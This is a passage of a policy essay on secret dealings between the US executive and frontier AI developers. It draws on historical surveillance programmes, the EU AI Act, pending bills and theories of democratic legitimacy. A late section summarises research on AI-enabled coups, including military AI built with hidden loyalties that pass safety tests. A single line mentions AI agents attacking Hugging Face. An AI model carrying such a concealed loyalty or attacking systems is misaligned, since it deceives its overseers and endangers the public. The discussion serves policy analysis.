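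Section 708 has no expiry date, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) notes. Most of the Act's other powers were due to end on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed them. These include the power to compel production, which Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic in February. President Biden used the Act to order AI developers to report on their training and safety tests, but Trump rescinded the order.

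The 2015 cybersecurity law that the government has cited to keep the review framework secret is temporary too. It lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025. In August 2026 the Senate passed a bill extending it only to 11 December, and Protect Democracy expected the House to agree. The administration has therefore tied part of its review to a law that Congress keeps renewing for a few months at a time.

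### What Europe did differently

The European Union began with legislation. The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the member states' governments approved it in May. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

The Act also called for a Code of Practice to explain how developers can meet these duties. Independent experts drafted it with comments from about a thousand participants, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta is still bound by the legal duties and must show that it complies in another way. A developer that stays out of the American framework has no equivalent duty under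 federal law.

Under the Act's timetable, the Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, the day after the American deadline for the review framework. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer has a right to be heard and can challenge a decision in the EU's courts, whereas Anthropic had few such protections on 12 June.

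But much of what the Commission learns will stay private. The Act requires officials and outside experts to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests. Developers that signed the safety chapter send the Commission a detailed report on each of their most capable models, but they must publish only a summary, and only when it is needed to deal with serious risks. Europeans may never see the result of an evaluation, even though they can read the law that allows it. The Act also excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not have settled the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

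Authorisation and openness are therefore separate questions. Congress has not voted on the American review framework, and that would still be true if the White House published all seven pages. A law authorising the framework could also let officials keep all of it secret.

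## What have legislatures done about secret dealings between companies and the executive?

Congress has usually dealt with secret arrangements between companies and the executive years after they began. In the best-documented American cases, companies helped intelligence agencies with surveillance because officials had privately assured them that they would be safe. Congress passed legislation in each case after the public had learned of the programme.

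### Thirty years of telegrams

In August 1945 Army codebreakers wanted to keep reading foreign governments' telegrams in peacetime. They asked the three main American companies that handled international telegrams for copies. The companies' lawyers advised that this would be illegal, but the executives agreed on the condition that the attorney general personally assure them that the government would protect them from lawsuits.

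The companies later sought more assurances. In 1947 Defense Secretary James Forrestal told executives from ITT and RCA that they would not face prosecution under the Truman administration, but that he could not speak for the next one. Forrestal's successor repeated the assurance in 1949. The Senate's Church Committee (1975) found that the companies had decided at the outset to keep no documents. The government had no documents except those on the 1947 and 1949 talks.

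The NSA took over the programme, code-named SHAMROCK, after Truman created the agency in 1952. According to the Church Committee's *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, the programme lasted until May 1975. RCA and ITT handed over the great bulk of their international messages, and the NSA picked out what it wanted. Western Union International sorted its own messages and supplied those of certain foreign targets, plus everything sent to one country. In the programme's last years, NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 telegrams a month.

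The companies had understood that the NSA would take only the messages of foreign intelligence targets. But from the early 1960s the agency kept a watch list of Americans, which came to include opponents of the Vietnam War. Because so little was in writing, the NSA could change the purpose of the programme without consulting the companies.

Congress found SHAMROCK partly by luck. L. Britt Snider, who joined the Church Committee's staff in 1975, recalls in *Unlucky SHAMROCK* that one of the first leads was a mention in CIA papers of a New York office where the NSA copied telegrams. The NSA stalled for months before a retired deputy director explained the programme to him.

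A House subcommittee under Bella Abzug was the first to hold a public hearing, in October 1975. Attorney General Edward Levi arrived unexpectedly to ask for a delay, but could not say which security interests the hearing would harm. Abzug went ahead, although RCA and ITT refused to testify without subpoenas. Within hours the Church Committee voted to hold its own public hearings, and in November it published its findings on SHAMROCK over President Ford's objections. *Hearing on the Interception of Non-Verbal Communications* (House Subcommittee on Government Information and Individual Rights, 1976) lists RCA's chairman as a witness. John Moss, a member of the subcommittee, understood RCA to be saying that it had no files on the matter.

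Congress can demand records from a company as well as from an agency, but the executive may try to stop it. In 1976 a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for the government's requests for help with wiretaps. AT&T was willing to comply, so the Justice Department sued to stop it. An appeals court declined to rule for either side and told the two branches to negotiate.

Anti-war protesters who had been under surveillance sued the NSA and the companies. In 1978 an appeals court accepted the government's claim that the evidence was a state secret, and the protesters could not prove their case without it.

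Later that year Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Democracy Now!'s *Church Committee Counsel Frederick Schwarz* links to the committee's findings. The Act set up a special court to approve wiretaps for foreign intelligence inside the United States. Before a company could help, Congress now required either a court order or a written certification from the attorney general or another authorised official that the law required no order, so telephone executives no longer had to rely on a cabinet member's word.

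### The telephone companies after 2001

In October 2001 President Bush authorised the NSA to intercept some international calls and emails of people in the United States without a court order, if it suspected that one party had links to al-Qaeda. The NSA also collected records of domestic calls in bulk. It needed help from telephone companies to do both.

The companies received letters at regular intervals. According to a later Senate Intelligence Committee report, every letter stated that the president had authorised the activities, and all but one added that the attorney general had found them lawful. The exception cited the president's own lawyer instead, apparently because the Justice Department's leaders had refused to approve the programme in March 2004. Qwest's former chief executive said through his lawyer that he had refused to take part because the government had no warrant.

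At first the White House briefed only the leaders of the two intelligence committees, who could not discuss the programme with colleagues or their own staff. After a briefing on 17 July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, wrote to Vice President Cheney by hand. He said he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not consult anyone who was, so he felt "unable to fully evaluate, much less endorse these activities". He kept a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope in the committee's secure rooms.

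The letter had no visible effect. When Rockefeller released it in 2005, the committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, argued that a senator with serious objections could have done more. He may have been right, but it is hard for a senator to draft a bill or consult a lawyer about a programme he is forbidden to mention. The briefings helped the White House, because Bush could tell the public that congressional leaders had heard about the programme more than a dozen times.

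The New York Times revealed the programme in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the administration's request. Customers then brought dozens of lawsuits against the telephone companies. In 2008 Congress passed a law that required courts to dismiss such a suit if the attorney general certified, for example, that the company had received a written assurance like those in the letters, even if the assurance was incorrect. A federal judge dismissed the cases the following year.

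The companies had a decent argument for protection. After the attacks of September 2001, a telephone company could not easily dispute a classified legal opinion it had never seen. In return for immunity, Congress got an investigation of the programme, because the 2008 law ordered government inspectors to conduct one and publish an unclassified report. But the immunity ended most of the lawsuits that might have shown whether the companies had broken the law. It also meant that a company could cooperate on weak legal grounds and be granted immunity later, while Qwest gained nothing from its caution.

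### Why both sides preferred a handshake

The law professor Jon Michaels (2008) examined these partnerships in *All the President's Spies*. Officials had good reasons to keep them informal, because a warrant requires a judge's approval and a formal programme is more likely to involve Congress. If a company agrees to help informally, officials may avoid both.

The companies had reasons too. Many executives wanted to help after the attacks. The companies also dealt with the government as a regulator and a customer, and they preferred not to tell their own customers about the arrangement. FedEx, one of Michaels's examples, opened some of its databases to officials and got a seat on a regional terrorism task force.

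Michaels wanted to change these incentives so that companies would insist on formal arrangements that Congress and the courts could examine. Congress had already tried something similar in the 1978 surveillance law, which specified the documents companies should ask for.

His explanation fits the events of June 2026 fairly well. OpenAI sells to the Pentagon and had just seen the Commerce Department take a rival's models offline. It then limited its launch after a request that officials never published. But OpenAI told its customers about the request immediately. AI companies have less reason to hide such cooperation than telephone companies did, because customers are less likely to object to a safety check than to the government listening to their calls.

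### Disclosure without a veto

Congress has a model for making the executive report its agreements. Around 1970, a Senate subcommittee learned that presidents had made secret military agreements with several countries. Congress responded with the Case-Zablocki Act of 1972, which required the State Department to send Congress the text of every international agreement other than a treaty within 60 days after the agreement took effect. If publication would harm national security, the text went only to the foreign affairs committees, which had to keep it secret.

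The Act gave Congress no power to veto an agreement, but members who had read one could ask questions, cut off funding or pass a law. Congress later required officials to write down oral agreements and report those as well.

In 2022 Congress extended the Act to some documents that are not legally binding, because governments often use them for important business. The State Department now has to report every month, describe the legal authority for each document and publish most of the texts. A non-binding document is covered if it could significantly affect foreign policy, or if the chair or senior minority member of a foreign affairs committee asks about it. The extension leaves out documents made under defence or intelligence authority.

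CAISI's memorandum with OpenAI falls outside the Act because OpenAI is an American company. CAISI's memorandum with UK AISI, a foreign government body, is much closer to what the Act covers. Congress could close this gap by requiring agencies to send it any agreement with a frontier developer within 60 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Officials could still make any agreement the law allows, but congressional committees would know what the government had promised.

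Such a duty would need some enforcement. *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (Oona Hathaway, Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith, 2020), which examined thousands of documents, found that the executive had often failed to report agreements properly or give an adequate legal basis for them.

### Asking by letter

No comparable duty covers agreements with AI developers, so members of Congress have had to ask for information by letter. Two Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick on 18 June, while Anthropic's models were offline. Their letter, available on Rep. Liccardo's website, contains twelve questions, including what evidence the department had, whether other public models could do the same things, and whether officials had first given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem. It also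 asks whether the department had sent such a letter to any other developer, which outsiders have no reliable way to find out.

The members wanted answers by 26 June and offered to hear secret material in a classified meeting. No written reply appears to be public. Jeffrey Kessler, Lutnick's export-control chief, later answered part of the letter when he testified that other departments had not formally reviewed the order.

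Five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials on 3 August, the day the White House said its review framework was complete. The full text comes from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). The senators accepted that the administration may have had real security concerns, but objected to decisions made case by case and out of public view. They asked for a reply within 30 days to nine questions, which included:

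- what standards officials use to decide that a model is dangerous enough to restrict;
- which laws they rely on;
- which agencies and officials make the decisions;
- how a company can see the evidence, respond and appeal;
- what officials will do to avoid pushing customers towards Chinese models.

The senators also asked how the administration records officials' requests for changes to a model, whether made "formally or informally", including those made under threat of export controls. This may be the most useful question in the letter, since investigators of SHAMROCK found almost nothing in writing.

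No reply to this letter appears to be public either, though the recipients may have answered the senators privately. CyberScoop's *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks* reported that none of the recipients immediately commented.

Export-control law entitles the chair and the senior minority member of the responsible committees to information that the government collects under that law. In July, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, used a statutory power to demand records on AI chips going to China, according to the committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). She could probably make a similar demand for records of the order to Anthropic. Such a demand would not help with the review framework, which is not based on export law.

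### Bills for mandatory testing

Some members of Congress want to replace voluntary testing with a legal duty. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require any developer whose systems exceed a set amount of computing power to have them tested by the Energy Department, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The two senators were still pressing for a vote on their AI legislation a year later (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

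On 29 September, the day companies signed the White House Accord, Senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips the usual steps but fails if a single senator objects. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would set up an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with enforceable standards. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

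Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected, saying the bill gave too much authority to the board and the department and that he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the growing number of state laws, and warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner". His procedural complaint was fair, since the bill did not yet have a number, but blocking it left the voluntary system in place. At the White House that day, House Speaker Mike Johnson praised the companies' principles but did not commit to writing a law.

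Other senators had been trying to negotiate a compromise. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that they were discussing a "duty of care" (an obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm) and a power for the commerce secretary to ask for proof. The draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). The talks had stalled by the end of September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Cruz said he was still working on a bill with the Senate majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Warner promised to keep pushing his own bill, according to Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026).

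In the House, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan began in June with a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In July they and others introduced the FRONTIER Act, which relied on audits and incident reports (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The bill defines a catastrophic risk partly by scale: a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The analysis *Congress moves at tech pace* calls it "a visibility bill at heart", though the bill also included an emergency power.

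Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran proposed a narrower bill requiring developers to be able to shut their systems down. A press release from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill*, claims that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic. This suggests that even members who questioned the order saw a need for some such power.

By early December the main proposals had become stronger. The table is based on a comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

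| Bill | Main sponsors | Who would test models | What the government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Two House Democrats and one Republican | Government evaluators working inside the companies | Block a release and limit how fast a developer's models improve |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Schiff, a Democrat | Independent organisations | Refuse the approval a model needs before release |
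| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, but not set binding safety standards |

None of these has become law. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only 18 months after it passed, when today's best models would be long out of date. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then must be reintroduced. Hashim and colleagues expect many more hearings and subpoenas once Democrats take control of Congress in January. The five senators who wrote in August would then be in the majority, but Trump could still veto a bill.

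### What the states require

States have already passed laws, including California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also bars them from punishing employees who warn of serious dangers.

When developers release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and state how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer can be fined for making a false statement about how well it follows its own framework. The federal commitments have no such penalty of their own.

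New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The penalty for a first violation is up to $1 million. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that the Illinois law is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Companies that signed the White House Accord promised to hire auditors, but Illinois will require audits by law.

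These laws allow some secrecy. California keeps incident reports out of its public records system, and developers may black out trade secrets or details that would endanger security. But they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can. The White House could likewise have published its seven-page review framework with redactions and explained them, instead of withholding the whole document.

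State laws can't fill the whole gap because they bind developers, not federal officials. A Californian might learn from a company's report that outsiders had tested a model, but not whether the model had crossed the NSA's threshold or which customers officials had turned away. States can also question developers directly. CyberScoop reports that 15 attorneys general asked OpenAI for more information about its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

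Federal legislation could remove some of these duties. The June House draft and the Senate compromise would both have overridden state laws, so the public might have lost state disclosures in exchange for federal oversight. The three December bills would leave stronger state laws in place.

### How far the comparison with surveillance holds

SHAMROCK is poor evidence that testing agreements conceal abuses. In the surveillance programmes, the government obtained people's private messages without their consent. Testing an AI model mostly doesn't involve private messages. When CAISI gives a model a set of hacking puzzles, it is examining the developer's own product, usually with the developer's agreement, much as an inspector examines a new aircraft.

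The law also differs. Federal law already restricted the disclosure of telegrams in 1945, and by 2001 the surveillance act generally required a court order for wiretaps, but no statute prohibits a company from showing its model to the government. The AI arrangements have also been much harder to hide. SHAMROCK lasted 30 years and the later programme stayed out of the press for four, while reporters had the order to Anthropic within days.

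The comparison is more useful for showing how informal deals change over time. Officials can widen the purpose of an arrangement without telling anyone, as the NSA did when it searched telegrams for the names of Americans. The review framework's vague reference to national security risks could let officials widen the review in the same way. Nobody has shown that officials have misused the review. If they did, an organisation that lost access to a model might have as much trouble proving it as the protesters had in 1978.

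Military and intelligence contracts most closely resemble SHAMROCK. An agency could use a model to analyse Americans' location records and messages, which would affect their privacy as directly as SHAMROCK did. The developer might know no more about it than the telegraph companies knew about the watch list, since Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. Congress has the strongest reason to demand the text of these contracts, but it would not receive them if it copied the Case-Zablocki Act's exemption for defence and intelligence.

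## Does government involvement make a developer's decisions more legitimate?

Nobody outside OpenAI or Anthropic chooses who decides when to release their models, although those decisions may affect millions of people. Officials now take part in some of these decisions by testing a model, asking for a delay or picking its first users. This could give the public more reason to accept the decisions, because the officials serve an elected government. But the government, like the developer, can keep its reasons private.

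### What officials can add

An official's authority goes back to an election. Voters chose the president, who appointed the senior officials, and the Senate confirmed many of them. A company's directors have no such link to the public, and OpenAI accepts that this matters. In a federal framework it proposed in June 2026, OpenAI wrote that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must set the rules (Khan, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, 2026).

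Elections are an imprecise way to hold the executive branch accountable for its arrangements with AI developers. President Trump is in his second term, so he can't run again. Voters can still punish his party, and in November 2026 they gave Democrats control of Congress, but they were weighing many issues besides AI.

Officials may also know things that a developer doesn't. An intelligence agency might learn, for instance, that foreign hackers are preparing to steal a model. Khan accepts that the government has unusual knowledge of weapons and foreign threats, but warns that the people who test models can't easily use it yet because agencies lack workable ways to share it with them.

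Private discussion can improve a decision too. The philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska recounts in *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026) that the British government refused an inquiry's request for the minutes of Cabinet meetings about invading Iraq, arguing that ministers must be able to challenge each other in private. *Open versus Closed Deliberation*, a chapter of the book *Secret Government*, goes further and argues that even legislators should deliberate behind closed doors. An official who thinks a model is too dangerous to sell may well say so more readily if the remark won't become public.

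Emergencies give the executive its best argument for acting without waiting for Congress. *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State* (Posner and Vermeule, 2009) compares the American responses to the September 2001 attacks and the 2008 financial crisis. Congress gave the executive large new powers both times. On the traditional view, which the paper names after James Madison, the executive should wait for Congress to debate and authorise its actions, or at most take temporary measures until Congress meets.

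Posner and Vermeule think the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, described modern crises better. *Mending Holes in the Rule of (Administrative) Law* (Criddle, 2010) explains Schmitt's reasoning that nobody can anticipate the details of an emergency, so no law can limit in advance what the government may need to do. According to Posner and Vermeule, legislators and judges know they are badly informed and face a public that wants quick action, so they can do little except give the executive the power it wants and trust it to act well.

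Something like this happened in June 2026. Officials heard about the weakness in Fable 5 on a Thursday night and acted the next day, and Congress could hardly have judged a technical report in that time. But the theory mainly describes who gains power in a crisis, which doesn't show that people have good reason to accept that power.

Posner and Vermeule's theory also gives the public an important role in restraining a president when the law doesn't. They think President Bush claimed less power in 2008 than in 2001 mainly because he had lost popularity and credibility. If they are right, secrecy weakens this restraint, because a president loses no credibility over a mistake the public never hears about.

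The most persuasive argument for government involvement may be that a developer acting alone can also decide in secret, and with even fewer checks. FOIA does not apply to the developer. Protect Democracy used the law to get at least a list of the government's withheld records, but could not have used it to make OpenAI list its internal memos on whether GPT-5.6 was safe to sell. A House committee could also question Jeffrey Kessler about the order to Anthropic, though such checks are slow and often weak.

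### Can good results be enough?

People can also accept a decision because it produces good results. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf called this output legitimacy. He distinguished it from input legitimacy, which comes from people having a say, directly or through representatives. Central banks depend heavily on output legitimacy. Hardly anyone votes on interest rates, but most people tolerate an independent bank if it keeps prices stable.

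Arrangements with the executive branch give the public little say, so their defenders have to justify them by their results. For example, government testers found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI fixed.

The financial crisis suggests that people forgive irregular methods if they work. In September 2008 the Treasury used a fund meant for stabilising the dollar to guarantee money-market funds, from which frightened savers were withdrawing their money. Philip Wallach observes in Law & Liberty's *The Adhoc-racy and the Rule of Law in the 2008 Financial Crisis* that even scholars who insist on strict legal rules have hardly criticised this, and that people tend to accept successful improvisation as legitimate.

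Wallach calls the officials' approach "adhocracy" because they never settled on clear principles. He finds this understandable in March 2008 but harder to defend later. The New Rambler Review's *Crisis Lawyering* quotes his remark that officials "often sought legitimacy as an afterthought".

Results can persuade people only if they can see them. A central bank's critics can check the official price figures every month, but the public has no similar way to check the White House's review of new models. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute complained that the public "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks".

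It is also hard to tell whether a review has worked, because no cyberattack occurs either way, whether the review prevented one or nobody was planning one. Officials could help by publishing how many models they had examined, how many serious flaws they had found and how many of those flaws the developers had fixed, which would reveal almost nothing useful to an attacker.

People also disagree about what counts as a good result. In *Deep Secrecy*, Pozen (2010) imagines that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention discover a new virus and say nothing for a while to avoid a panic. Their scientists may be the best judges of how the virus spreads, but they have no special skill in deciding whether preventing panic matters more than letting people take precautions. Similarly, the NSA's experts can measure how well a model hacks, but their expertise can't settle whether keeping it from criminals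 justifies also keeping it from a small hospital that needs it for defence.

### What does the government owe the public?

A government can do something useful without having the right to do it. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) asks what power is used for, how it is used, and by whom. Good results answer only the first question. To use power properly, officials must follow rules that people know in advance, treat like cases alike, and let those affected see the reasons and respond. They must also have authority from the people they govern, which Lazar thinks requires a democratic process.

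Lazar argues that a government can't give someone authority unless a reasonably competent citizen can check that it has done so. Suppose a town decides to appoint 100 special constables to deal with litter. A computer picks them at random and notifies them privately, and nobody keeps a record. One constable then orders a resident to pick up some rubbish that she didn't drop. Neither she nor anyone else in the street can find out whether the constable is genuine. Lazar concludes that the town failed to give the constables authority.

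A hospital that wants early access to a model could be in a similar position. If an official turned it down, the hospital could not look up the official's criteria or find out whether that official was the right person to decide.

Lazar mainly writes about government by computer, such as secret software that influences bail decisions, but the argument covers any high-stakes power to set or enforce rules for others. It therefore applies more strongly to officials who choose which organisations may use a model, because they are much closer to governing than CAISI's testers, who give advice that developers can ignore.

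In Lazar's view, officials owe explanations mainly to the whole political community, not just to those directly affected. Convincing Anthropic in private that Fable 5 was dangerous would not have been enough, because officials were using a power that belongs to the public. Lazar does not ask for an explanation of every decision, but people need to be able to check that the system as a whole follows proper rules. Officials could largely meet this demand for the review framework by publishing its procedure and legal basis.

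Mokrosinska (2018), in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, quotes the philosopher Christopher Kutz's claim that secrecy strikes at the foundation of "the government's right to rule". A citizen who doesn't know what the state is doing can neither agree nor disagree with it, so the state can't claim to be carrying out that citizen's will. The law review article *Secret Law* (2018) is more moderate, accepting that secret law serves real security purposes and offering criteria for telling the worst examples from fairly harmless ones.

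Joint decisions also make it harder to know whom to blame. Dennis Thompson, a political theorist, called this "the problem of many hands". Suppose officials examine a model for 30 days, the developer releases it, and criminals use it to shut down a water system. The developer can say that the government examined the model and did not object. Officials can reply that the review was voluntary and that the order gave them no power to stop the release. Both statements might be true, and a voter would still not know who made the mistake.

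Customers may also read too much into a government review. When the Food and Drug Administration approves a drug, people know it could have refused. Officials running the AI review have no power to refuse under the executive order, yet Commerce Secretary Lutnick wrote that they had worked to "approve" Fable 5.

OpenAI's proposed framework would have some of the same weakness. Khan notes that it would make testing by CAISI mandatory but would not let CAISI block a release. If the testers missed their deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a system in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. A "reviewed by the government" label would mean much more under Anthropic's plan, because officials would have to take responsibility for allowing a model's release.

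### When a few people control powerful AI

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, published by the research organisation Forethought, examines a more extreme danger. People who seized power in the past needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers could refuse to fire, and civil servants could refuse orders or warn the public. The paper argues that sufficiently advanced AI could remove this protection by letting a leader replace those people with machines that obey.

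Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three ways a person or small group could use AI to take power. A head of state or a general could openly staff the army and government with AI systems loyal only to that leader. The head of an AI company could build a secret loyalty into military robots, which would pass their safety tests and later take part in a coup. Or a few people in a company or government could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use their advantage in hacking, weapons design, planning and persuasion to gain power gradually.

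This warning is about AI that is more capable than people across a wide range of work, and nobody has shown that any official or executive is planning such a thing. It still matters for the design of executive arrangements, because institutions are easier to set up before anyone has that much power. The paper calls for more government oversight of frontier developers, which would make a secret loyalty harder to hide. But it also recommends that developers share their best systems with several independent groups, and that governments buy AI for critical purposes from more than one supplier.

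The existing arrangements fit this advice only in part. The Pentagon has several suppliers, but it blacklisted the one that refused two uses of its model, which may discourage the others from setting their own limits. Access also extends to trusted partners outside the government and the developer, but if officials choose these partners in secret, the public can't tell whether they are independent of those officials.

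Wider access has dangers too. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that once models as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos become common, a much smaller group could disrupt a country at a critical moment. This risk is a good reason to limit who gets such a model first, but it doesn't justify letting a handful of officials and executives choose the recipients without any outside check. Congressional committees, inspectors general or a court could see the list without it being made public.

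### Secrets kept under public rules

Some secrecy may be legitimate if the public has accepted the rules for it. In *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, Gutmann and Thompson (2004) argue that leaders in a democracy must justify their decisions with reasons that citizens can understand and answer. They allow secret operations if someone justifies the secrecy itself "at some point in a deliberative process". Thompson calls this "second order publicity about first order secrecy", a phrase that *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* repeats. Without learning the secret, the public can still argue about whether officials should be allowed to keep it.

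School students accept that they can't see an exam paper in advance because they know the syllabus, who marks the answers and how to appeal. A classified benchmark could be acceptable for roughly the same reasons if developers and the public knew what it covered, who applied it and how to contest a result.

Mokrosinska uses a similar idea to answer Kutz. She argues that citizens can authorise a decision without knowing its content, much as people can be bound by a law they haven't read. Citizens need to approve the rules for making such decisions, and there must be some way to hold officials to those rules, such as releasing the records later. Kutz could reply that the records may come out too late to prevent harm. That is true, but treating it as decisive would rule out nearly every government secret, including the date of a police raid.

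The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains Immanuel Kant's view that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its guiding principle could not be made public. This test applies to the principle rather than to each action, so police can keep the date of a raid secret if they can openly defend the rule that lets them do so. Announcing the date would defeat the purpose of the raid, but announcing the rule would not.

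Officials could openly defend a rule of keeping test questions secret so that developers can't train on the answers, but they could not openly defend a rule of giving early access to companies that have helped the president. No published evidence shows that officials favor companies in this way, but outsiders can't rule it out because the criteria for trusted partners are unpublished.

Executive Order 14409 partly meets Gutmann and Thompson's standard. Trump announced that the benchmark would be classified, so anyone could object. But the order did not say that the framework would also be secret, and officials did not give their main reasons for withholding it until October, after a lawsuit.

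The administration can reasonably reply that Congress debated FOIA in public and wrote its exemptions, so an agency that properly uses one is keeping a secret with the permission of elected representatives. Pozen argues more generally that if the public votes for a system of secrecy and officials apply it faithfully, the secrecy can count as "a victory for democracy". This argument works well for a developer's trade secrets but less well for the framework, because nobody has yet established that the exemptions cover it.

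Gutmann and Thompson add that people need a chance to challenge secret evidence later. President Bush relied partly on secret intelligence to justify the invasion of Iraq, and his reasons did not hold up when critics could finally examine them. They also accept that citizens have to trust experts on technical matters, but only if the trust has some basis, such as a good record or other experts who check the work. CAISI was building such a record by publishing test results under its own name. The pause on publication in June made it harder for outsiders to judge whether its experts still deserve that trust.

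### Known secrets and hidden ones

People can challenge a secret only if they know it exists. Pozen takes this idea from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who wrote about private disputes. If an employee knows that her boss held a meeting about her work but not what anyone said there, the discussion is a shallow secret, and she can ask about it. If she doesn't know there was a meeting, the discussion is a deep secret.

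Pozen argues that government secrets lie on a scale between these extremes, and measures their depth by how many people know, what sorts of people know, how much they know and when they learn it. Who knows matters because a secret shared only among like-minded officials meets little resistance. Pozen's example is a CIA plot to kill a foreign leader. If a few Justice Department lawyers learn of it, they may object that it is illegal, even though the public still knows nothing.

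By these measures, the review framework is a fairly shallow secret. The public knows that it exists, when officials finished it, and that it is seven pages long. Several companies have heard its contents. This is why outsiders could sue over it and senators could ask detailed questions.

Individual decisions under the framework may be much deeper secrets. If officials privately asked a developer to remove a feature or drop a customer, and the developer agreed, outsiders might never suspect anything had happened. The order to Anthropic became public quickly because two models disappeared, but an order about an unreleased model would leave no such sign.

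Knowing that officials and AI developers talk doesn't help anyone ask about a particular threat or promise. The administration might reply that the talks aren't really hidden, since everyone knows they happen. But as Pozen points out, almost any secret looks shallow if it is described vaguely enough. Everyone knew that the government was fighting terrorism, for example, without knowing what it was doing to fight it.

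Deep secrecy sometimes has advantages. If officials were trying to catch a spy inside an AI company, even a hint of the investigation might ruin their chances. But this would justify keeping a particular investigation secret, not a standing procedure that officials apply to one model after another.

Mokrosinska gives another reason to distrust hidden secrets. A government can tell people not to look at a classified file, but it can't do so while concealing that the file exists. She concludes that this kind of restriction has no authority over the people it keeps out.

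Pozen's solutions include rules that make officials disclose that a secret exists without revealing its contents. For AI, the government could regularly publish the number of orders and requests it makes to developers, sorted into broad types such as "delay a release" or "limit access". If the count showed zero orders and 40 requests, Congress would learn that officials were relying on requests instead of orders, without learning which companies or weaknesses were involved.

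### Is there time for Congress to act?

Developers may release several models while a bill is in committee, so defenders of executive arrangements can fairly argue that any law about model capabilities would be out of date before it took effect.

Congress can act quickly when it has to, as it did in 2008. On 20 September the Treasury sent it a three-page draft bill asking for $700 billion to buy mortgage assets. The draft would have barred courts from reviewing the Treasury's decisions. The House rejected a revised bill on 29 September, and share prices plunged. Congress then passed another version, which became law on 3 October, 13 days after the Treasury's request.

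The changes Congress made in those 13 days matter as much as its speed. The final law allowed some court review and set up several oversight bodies. It released the money in stages and gave Congress a chance to block the last $350 billion. The Treasury had to publish the details and price of each purchase within two business days, and its power to buy assets would end within two years. By comparison, the president gave officials 60 days to write the AI review framework, and they have published none of it.

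Posner and Vermeule read the same events as evidence for their own view, correctly noting that Congress still gave the Treasury the core of what it wanted. They also acknowledge that Congress cut back the executive's first proposals considerably in 2001, when the sense of emergency was even stronger. Even if Congress cannot refuse the executive power in a crisis, it may still be able to attach conditions.

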